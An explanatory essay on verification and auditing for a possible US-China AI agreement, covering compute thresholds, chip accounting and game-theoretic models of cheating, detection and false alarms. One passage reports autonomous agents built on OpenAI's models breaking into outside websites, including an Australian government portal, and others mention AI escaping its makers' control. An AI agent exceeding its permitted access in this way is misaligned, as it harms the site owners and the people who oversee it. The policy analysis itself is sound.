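# Verification and third-party auditing in international AI agreements: when they help rivals cooperate and when they do not

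## What would an AI agreement limit, and what does each side not know?

Verification, in an international agreement, means the procedures that give one party evidence about whether another is keeping its promises. Arms control has depended on it for decades. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads, satellites photographed missile fields, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects nuclear plants. Researchers have recently asked whether similar procedures could support an agreement between states to limit or pace the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China in mind. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest thinking of the whole subject as how these two countries would each check that the other was following a bilateral deal.

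Besides the technical problems of hardware and inspection, a government weighing an AI agreement lacks information about its rival. It does not know how good the rival's systems are, what the rival would do with a lead, or whether secret work will continue after the signing. It may also misjudge what the rival's legislature will accept. Economists call facts like these private information, meaning that they are relevant to the deal but only one party knows them. Inspectors and auditors matter because they can reveal some of this information to the other side. They cannot reveal all of it, and some of what they do reveal may be exactly what the inspected state wanted to keep secret.

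### A reference agreement

In the simple agreement used as an example here, two states, A and B, promise to declare every AI training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing. A training run is the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The agreed amount is called a compute threshold and is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation. A state cheats only if it carries out an undeclared run above the threshold.

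Under this modest deal, either state may train as large a system as it likes, provided it tells the other. Each gets notice in return, which matters because of the risk of breakout, a secret advance that wins a decisive advantage before the other side can respond. The response window is the time between the start of the secret advance and the moment when a response comes too late. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A stricter treaty that capped the size of training runs or spaced them out would keep the problems of the modest deal and add its own, since it would still need declarations and a way to catch undeclared runs.

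Where to set the limit is a separate question, but 10²⁵ FLOP is adequate for working through examples. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 used roughly that much, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties above the same number. Negotiators today would need newer data and probably a higher figure.

### Why computing is what inspectors would count

The hardware that turns an algorithm into a frontier model is much harder to hide than the algorithm itself, which fits on a memory stick. The hardware fills buildings, draws megawatts of power and comes from very few factories. Scher and Thiergart call chips the fundamental substrate of AI development and point out that their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Wasil and colleagues note that the processors in data centres also produce heat that is hard to mask from infrared cameras, and that an analyst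 who knows how much electricity a site receives can estimate how many operations it has performed.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling (round figures, for illustration only), then 5,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and draw about seven megawatts. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

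An honest state can use the same numbers to prove that it has not broken the agreement. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 6.9 million chip-hours. If B can account for all but 5 million hours of its chips' working time, it cannot have reached that threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this argument, called compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. But a chip running all year supplies 8,760 hours, so only about 800 chips missing from the register for a year would be enough to hide one forbidden run. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take about 8,000 missing chips, which is one reason a verifier might prefer a higher threshold even though it lets more systems go undeclared.

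Researchers disagree mildly about whether to look for data centres or track chips. Wasil and colleagues include satellite imagery and energy monitoring among their ten verification methods, but concede that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, arguing that covert sites may be hard to find and that distributed training lets many data centres work as one. Their argument seems stronger. Without an agreement, developers build in a few huge, conspicuous places, but a state that meant to break a ban on secret training runs would have good reason to spread them across many sites. Ten sites sharing the seven megawatts above would draw 700 kilowatts each, no more than a big office building.

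Counting computation also misses things that no amount of diligence would fix:

- Algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a system that costs 10²⁵ FLOP now will cost a quarter of that in two years, and its developer will have nothing to declare.
- Developers can add ability after the main training run, through further training or by letting a finished model compute for longer on each task. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run but allow that a future agreement may have to cover these later stages.
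- The size of a run says little about what the model is for. It is a proxy for risk, and Scher and Thiergart themselves claim no more than that it sometimes works as one.

A determined state could also hide computing power in cruder ways. Wasil and colleagues mention data centres underground or inside power plants, older chips, and domestically made chips that never pass through customs. The argument for limiting computing power is that everything else is harder to count, but most of the technical methods for counting it well still need years of research.

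### Four kinds of private information

Even a perfect count of chips would answer only one of the questions that divide A from B.

| Kind | What A does not know about B | The question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How strong B's best systems are | Do states take more care when they can see each other's capabilities? |
| Intention | Whether B would exploit an advantage | Can a state show good intentions by accepting inspection? |
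| Compliance | Whether B is carrying out a secret run | How often must a verifier catch cheating for restraint to pay? |
| Ratifier's preferences | Which deals B's legislature would accept | How does uncertainty at home change the bargaining, and can an outside endorsement help? |

Neither government can be sure that its estimate of the gap in AI capability is right, but these estimates already shape the diplomacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that President Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

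Intentions are harder to observe than capabilities because there is no object to measure. In 2026, autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, wrote that if such agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The state whose systems were breached might have complete logs of the break-in and still not know what anyone intended.

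Unlike both, compliance is a choice rather than a trait, and game theorists call it a hidden action. B may be as ambitious and unfriendly as A believes and still comply because it expects A to catch any cheating. A well-meaning B may cheat because it fears that A is already cheating. B's compliance last year is therefore weaker evidence about its intentions than it seems.

Negotiators have to guess what the other side's ratifier, the domestic actor whose consent a deal needs, would accept. In the United States, a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", while Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a cabinet split over chip sales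 to China, with the commerce secretary in favour and the treasury secretary more hawkish. A Chinese negotiator has to infer from all this the American win-set, meaning every deal the ratifier would prefer to no deal. An American negotiator has even less evidence, because China debates such matters mostly in private. Both negotiators also may not know the limits of their own side.

The four kinds overlap in practice. An inspector who reads a data centre's records to look for a secret run may also learn how B trains its models and how good they are. Collateral disclosure is anything a verifier learns beyond whether B kept the rule. It creates a transparency-security trade-off, because B must show enough to prove compliance but hide enough to stay safe. This raises the puzzle of why states refuse inspections even when the inspections would make a deal possible.

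### Verifiers, auditors and endorsers

The verifier is whoever gathers and judges the evidence about compliance. Under the reference agreement, that could be A's own intelligence service, studying satellite photographs of B, or an international inspectorate that counts chips in both countries and reports to both. The inspectorate is a third-party auditor, a verifier that is neither the inspected party nor its rival and that passes its findings to others. This affects collateral disclosure because B may let a neutral body see records that it would never show to A. However, A must then decide whether to believe the auditor.

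An endorser vouches for a deal rather than auditing compliance with it. Suppose a retired general with a hawkish reputation tells wavering senators that the deal is sound. He has inspected nothing in B and reports no finding about compliance. His approval is informative because he understands the deal better than the senators do and they know roughly what he wants. An auditor's private preferences are mostly a source of bias to allow for, but much of what an endorser's approval conveys depends on his preferences. Approval from someone who dislikes most arms control counts for more than approval from someone who likes every treaty. One organisation can do both jobs, auditing compliance one year and testifying for renewal the next, though the testimony may then cast doubt on its audit.

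### Why either side would cheat

How much a verifier can help depends on why a state would break the agreement. Two simple games cover the main reasons. In both tables, each state either complies or cheats. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and larger is better. The numbers only rank the outcomes and were chosen for easy arithmetic.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B complies | B cheats |
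|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both cheat and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would gain from a secret run even if it were certain that B would comply.

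The trust dilemma, which game theorists also call the stag hunt:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that a secret advance over a compliant rival is now worth less than mutual restraint. If B complies, A does best to comply too, and A cheats only if it expects B to cheat. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B complies. Complying gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Cheating gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Complying is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Even if both states want the agreement to work, it can fail because each suspects the other will cheat.

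The games require different things from a verifier. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence of cheating helps only if the risk of being caught, and of A's response, makes cheating less attractive than it was. In a trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough.

People disagree about whether AI is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, largely because they disagree about what a secret lead is worth. Anyone who thinks a rushed system could escape its maker's control and harm the winner along with everyone else has reason to see a trust dilemma, while those who expect a lead to bring lasting military or economic advantage at tolerable risk will see a prisoner's dilemma. American officials voiced something like both views on 20 November 2026. Trump told reporters that super intelligence, his name for AI, "may be too super" and that he and Xi Jinping would therefore set joint guardrails. Treasury Secretary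 Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such remarks are poor evidence of what a government would do if it had secretly gained a lead.

The standard way to model that uncertainty uses types and beliefs. A player's type is a fixed trait that others cannot observe, such as which of the two tables describes its payoffs. A belief is the probability that another player assigns to each type, and updating means revising that probability when new evidence arrives.

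In a simple example, A has trust-dilemma payoffs and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B has them too. B will comply if it has those payoffs (the cooperative type) and cheat if it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs (the exploitative type). A's estimate of *p* is therefore 0.4, which is below one half, so A cheats. Now B offers to open a large data centre to inspectors. A thinks the cooperative type would make this offer 90 per cent of the time and the exploitative type 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, 36 would be cooperative states that make the offer (90 per cent of 40) and 18 would be exploitative states that make it (30 per cent of 60). Given the offer, the chance that B is cooperative is 36 out of 54, or two thirds, so A now complies. If both types had been equally likely to make the offer, A's estimate would have stayed at 40 per cent.

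### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Washington promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing "in" November. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training, a threshold or an inspector. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further exchanges but described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing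 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Like the reference agreement, an incident channel rests on a duty to report once a threshold is crossed, but nobody has set that threshold yet. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a similar agenda for November, covering a shared definition of major risk, deadlines for notification, and consequences for a side that fails to notify. The commentary does not address whether anyone could detect such a failure, which is a verification problem.

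Later announcements covered less than that agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release; ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day without giving their content, a timetable or a method. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was still debating what the next round should cover, and proposed the duties that developers must meet before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of that round, but no report that it took place had appeared by early December.

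The US and China are already in dispute over the chips that a verifier would want to count. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced processors, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry objected on 1 December that such curbs aim to suppress its AI industry, The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported. Export controls could both help and hinder an agreement. Scher and Thiergart observe that they concentrate computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join a verification scheme. They add that if controls and tight security preserved the American lead, Washington might manage for a time with domestic regulation instead of a treaty. If China reads the controls the same way, it has less reason to open its data centres. The next occasion to talk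 is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before the US-China trade truce expires. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) expects Trump and Xi to meet there.

As far as the public record shows, no verified international limit on frontier AI exists. The closest these talks came to one is an understanding, which Bessent described after Shenzhen, that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI system's decision alone. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping the technology under human control but includes no restriction on military systems. The article also notes that Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither government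 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is hard to see how an inspector could tell afterwards how much thought a commander gave to a machine's recommendation. A compute threshold would at least give inspectors a quantity to measure. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

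## How often must cheating be caught for restraint to pay?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each state gets 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat, and 4 if it cheats while the other complies. Suppose B starts a secret training run, and A resumes its own development if it finds out in time, so that both end up racing. If *q* is the chance that A finds out in time, cheating gives B an average of 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 2*q*. Complying gives it 3, so B does better to comply whenever *q* is above one half, even if A would miss almost half of all secret runs.

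The same calculation works for other payoffs. Let C be what a state gets when both comply, T (for temptation) what it gets from a breakout that the other side fails to answer, and R what it gets in an open race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when C ≥ (1 − *q*)T + *q*R, which rearranges to the deterrence condition, *q* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). The numerator is how much more a state gets from successful cheating than from mutual compliance, and the denominator is how much more it gets from successful cheating than from an open race.

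Monitoring also costs something, and either state can refuse to sign. If each pays *k* for inspections, joining is worthwhile only when C − *k* ≥ R, which is the participation condition. So *k* can be at most C − R, or 1 in the example. There is a tradeoff between the two conditions, because extra inspections strengthen deterrence but reduce the gain from joining.

### A worked example

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the two conditions in a model of a pause. The leader (A) and the follower (B) both stop improving their most capable systems but continue safety research. This pause is stricter than the reference agreement, but the temptation to attempt a breakout is the same.

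Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4. Under the deal, or after an open race, it expects half of that control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Multiplying what a country stands to enjoy by its chance of surviving, then subtracting the cost, gives four payoffs:

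- Both comply (C): 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- Successful breakout (T): 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Open race (R): 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances (S): 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Deterrence then requires a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is lower than in the first example because B would gain little from a successful breakout over complying, compared with what it would lose if A responded.

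Detection has to come within the response window, so Gan adds time to the calculation. If a secret programme is under way, evidence of it arrives at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Putting this in place of *q* and taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w*.

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If B would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, *m* must be at least 0.0319 a month. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find the programme, but they would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the 12 months B needs.

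Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country. The gain from the deal is C − R = 1.5, so a country will join only if *m* is at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring cheating at the start of the pause requires an *m* of 0.0319, which costs each country 27 × 0.0319 = 0.86. Each country keeps 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so the deal is possible.

But if B tried a breakout anyway, it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring makes a breakout no better than compliance for B, but it leaves A badly protected if B misjudges the odds. To hold the chance of success to 10 per cent, A would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Even if they spent the entire gain from the deal on inspections, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time.

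A may also be wrong about B's payoffs. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 to B instead of 3.2, A would have to catch half of all attempts, and monitoring at that level would cost slightly more than the deal is worth. Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) discusses this difficulty for arms treaties, using a game in which one side sees only noisy evidence of whether the other has complied. One earlier remedy, which he calls ad hoc, was to maximise "excess deterrence", that is, to add a margin above the bare minimum. That is sensible, but A could not afford a margin in the altered example.

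Deterrence also requires A to carry out its threat. After a finding, A gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Fear of a race gives both sides a reason to sign, but if the chance of catastrophe in an open race were above 53 per cent, with everything else unchanged, A would prefer to wait. B could then cheat openly, and better inspectors would make no difference. Gan finds this problem when he replaces his mild risk figures with a grimmer scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the deal then holds only until month 10.4.

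### Why the deal gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by absorbing ideas that leak or spread from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but tapers off as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. Its progress therefore slows, and it takes 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

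Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. A secret programme that begins later starts from the same capability but with more hardware, so it takes less time to catch up. The response window therefore shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

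| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so the deal becomes worse than racing at some point between months 18 and 24. The deterrence and participation conditions both hold with equality when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would be willing to fund enough inspection.

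If a treaty fixed its inspection standard at signing, the standard would become inadequate even earlier. Detecting a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but if the breakout begins in month 12, detection ten months later comes more than a month after the follower has caught up.

Gan varies the assumptions to see what happens to the last date on which the deal can hold:

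| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power, still six months behind | Never starts |
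| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |

At half the cost, the deal lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts anyway. If the cost doubles, deterrence would require a window of 13.79 months, but the follower can catch up in 12.

Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors also check this. The promise lapses if either side cheats, so it makes only the compliant outcome safer. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under compliance from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and doesn't change the other payoffs. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries can devote more to catching it, so the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

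Cheating is harder to deter when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it closes the gap. If it has as much computing power as the leader and starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A deal could still start in this case if monitoring were half the price, because the shortest workable window would then be 3.45 months. If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and the outcome depends on how long a lead must be to become decisive. If China is as close behind the United States as McGuire thinks, these cases are more relevant than the main one.

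Negotiators should not put much weight on the exact date of month 18.9, because Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an invented number. His finding that the window shrinks is better supported, since it holds in every variant he tries that has a window at all. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed five-year verified pause between the United States and China. It also suggests that a long pause should limit how many chips each country owns as well as how it uses them, although Gan takes the growth in chips as given and does not model such a limit.

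Other assumptions in the model also favor verification. Every finding is true and public, and the model counts the resources that inspections use but not the harm from any secrets that inspectors learn. The countries make one round of decisions, without renewals or renegotiation. Gan used an AI system, Anthropic's Claude, to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The two conditions are easy to check by hand, but the catch-up times depend on the simulation.

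I would put more weight on another assumption, which concerns what a breakout achieves.

In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader regains the lead.

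Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with the best monitoring the governments can afford, because if A expects B to cheat, A does better to cheat as well. Monitoring that meets both conditions makes restraint possible, but each government must still expect it of the other.

### If a secret lead is worth less than restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma does not describe a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour a race assume, but argue that this makes racing disastrous even for the likely winner. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be extremely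 dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow their own constitution.

On this view, a state prefers mutual restraint to a secret lead, which makes the game a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, cheating on a compliant rival 2, mutual racing 1, and complying while the rival cheats 0. (Their printed table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If *p* is state A's estimate of the chance that state B complies, complying gives A 10*p* and cheating gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Complying is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so A could do best by complying even if it thought B was probably cheating. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and that treaties would need little enforcement.

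To test the argument, suppose a secret lead over a compliant rival is worth 11 instead of 2. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes A comply without monitoring. However, the deterrence condition requires a detection chance of only (11 − 10)/(11 − 1), or 10 per cent. If a secret lead is worth 20, the figure rises to 53 per cent. Imperfect verification can therefore work in a prisoner's dilemma too, provided the gain from cheating is modest compared with what the cheater would lose if discovered. But the claim about enforcement no longer holds, because in a prisoner's dilemma detection deters only if a response follows.

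Their conclusion also depends on what each government believes. Katzke and Futerman imagine the United States on the verge of superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead. Verification would change that decision if it lowered the perceived chance of China building the system to below 10 per cent.

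The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a rule for telling the two games apart. In its model, two equal states can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most economic and military tasks, at a normal or an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, its chance improves, but the resulting system is more dangerous to both states.

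Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the shared harm from accelerating is 1, each state gains by accelerating whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 2, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. Abraham and colleagues argue that verification matters in both cases, since a state that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. They assume that both governments have the same information and agree about the size of the risk, which are strong assumptions to make about Washington and Beijing.

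In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then the states earn ordinary returns from AI. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating is worth a net 0.6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, a state will stay cautious if caution earns it at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to earn 0.6 more. In this model, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI looks closer. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the outcome worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

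### When self-interest alone favours a pause

A state might also pause without any promise from its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for this to happen. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale.

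Take two equal rivals in a contest where the loser gets nothing, with the authors' moderate setting for technological uncertainty. If both pause, each wins half the time. Racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning to about 68 per cent, so it pays 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × the cost of catastrophe). That is less than the 0.5 from pausing once the cost is above about 0.76. If the rival races, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 2.17. Roussel and colleagues name the resulting regions:

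- Below 0.76, both states race (Preemption).
- Between 0.76 and 2.17, each will pause if it expects the other to pause (Trust).
- Above 2.17, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time on equal terms and the loss from a catastrophe is 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races even if the leader pauses. Monitoring would then have to concentrate on the laggard, much as it does in Gan's main example.

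The two states could do without verification only in Safe Harmony, which requires governments to think losing control is more than twice as bad as a safe win is good. With less technological uncertainty, this threshold rises to nearly nine times for equal rivals, because a state that races is more confident of winning. A smaller prize for the winner lowers the thresholds.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving in the right direction, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. This evidence shows growing concern about AI, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a Chinese or American victory. The model's assumptions also favour pausing. If both states pause, one still wins and its system is perfectly safe, so "pause" here means something closer to slow and flawless development.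 Two of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

### What false alarms do to a deal

Gan's inspectors never accuse a compliant state, but real inspectors would. A faulty power meter or a clerical error in a chip register could look like a hidden training run. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector starts with the hypothesis that the state has complied and decides whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and with a given set of instruments, reducing the chance of one usually increases the chance of the other.

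*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that these two error rates are enough to find the inspector's best test if timing does not affect the payoffs. Timing does matter in an AI pause, because a correct finding is useless after the response window has closed. The problem also differs from ordinary statistics because the inspected state knows about the test and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

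Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating. Its inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm against 5 per cent of compliant states. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 involve cheating and produce 90 alarms, while the 900 compliant cases produce 45. So 90 of the 135 alarms, or 67 per cent, are correct, and the other third are false.

With Gan's payoffs, A does better to ignore the alarm than to restart its programme. Restarting gives A 1.0. Ignoring the alarm gives it 0.6 if B is cheating and 2.5 if B is not, for an expected payoff of about 1.23. A would restart only if the chance of cheating were above 79 per cent. But if B can predict that A will ignore the alarm, the inspectors' 90 per cent detection rate will not deter B from cheating.

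In a simplified game where only B can cheat, B cheats about 17 per cent of the time in equilibrium, just often enough to make an alarm worth acting on. A acts on roughly 37 per cent of alarms, just often enough to keep B from cheating more. A could do better by committing in advance to act on every alarm. B would then always comply, so every alarm would be false, and A would have to punish a state it had good reason to think innocent.

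O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, explains a similar puzzle from the Cold War, when American officials wanted verification that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. A more reliable system gives an inspector more reason to trust a suspicious reading, but also more reason to doubt that the other side would have dared to cheat. Successful deterrence can therefore make the evidence more ambiguous. If it lowers the chance of cheating in the example from 10 to 2 per cent, an alarm means cheating only 27 per cent of the time.

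Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds another paradox, that states use verification technology less often as it gets better. For example, if A needs a 32 per cent overall chance of detection and each inspection catches 40 per cent of violations, A has to inspect 80 per cent of the time. If each inspection catches 80 per cent, A can inspect half as often. Fewer inspections also mean fewer occasions for a false alarm.

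If each country undergoes an inspection every three months, there are 16 inspections in two years. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each inspection and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 per cent. If either side restarts its paused work after any alarm, a deal that both have kept is more likely than not to collapse within two years.

Each side can blame the collapse on the other's bad faith. A sees an alarm and restarts. B knows that it complied, so it concludes that A was looking for a pretext, and B restarts too. Each now has evidence that the other was never serious, which will make the next negotiation harder. B may also prepare for this by keeping a programme ready to restart, and inspectors who find the preparations will have another reason to raise an alarm.

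Whether a deal survives an alarm depends on the payoffs. After the alarm in the example, A thinks there is a 33 per cent chance that B is complying. In the trust dilemma of the previous section, A needs that chance to be at least 50 per cent to go on complying, so one alarm ends the deal. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, A needs only 11 per cent, so the deal survives. Probably the best argument for their optimism about imperfect verification is that states can go on complying after an alarm if mutual restraint is valuable enough.

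False alarms do more harm in Gan's example. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a false alarm ends the deal even though both sides comply. Compliance is then worth a little less, so A has to detect 35 per cent of breakouts instead of 32, and both countries have less to spend on detection. The shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to about 8.2 months, which brings the last supportable date forward from month 18.9 to between months 12 and 15. If the chance of a false alarm ending the deal is above about 16 per cent, the deal cannot start.

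A can guard against false alarms by checking again before it responds. If a second, independent inspection also raises an alarm, the chance that B is cheating rises from 67 to 97 per cent. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 17 per cent. The inspections must be independent because two teams that read the same faulty meter will make the same mistake. A second inspection also takes time. In Gan's model, delaying A's response by two months would bring the last supportable date forward to month 10.9.

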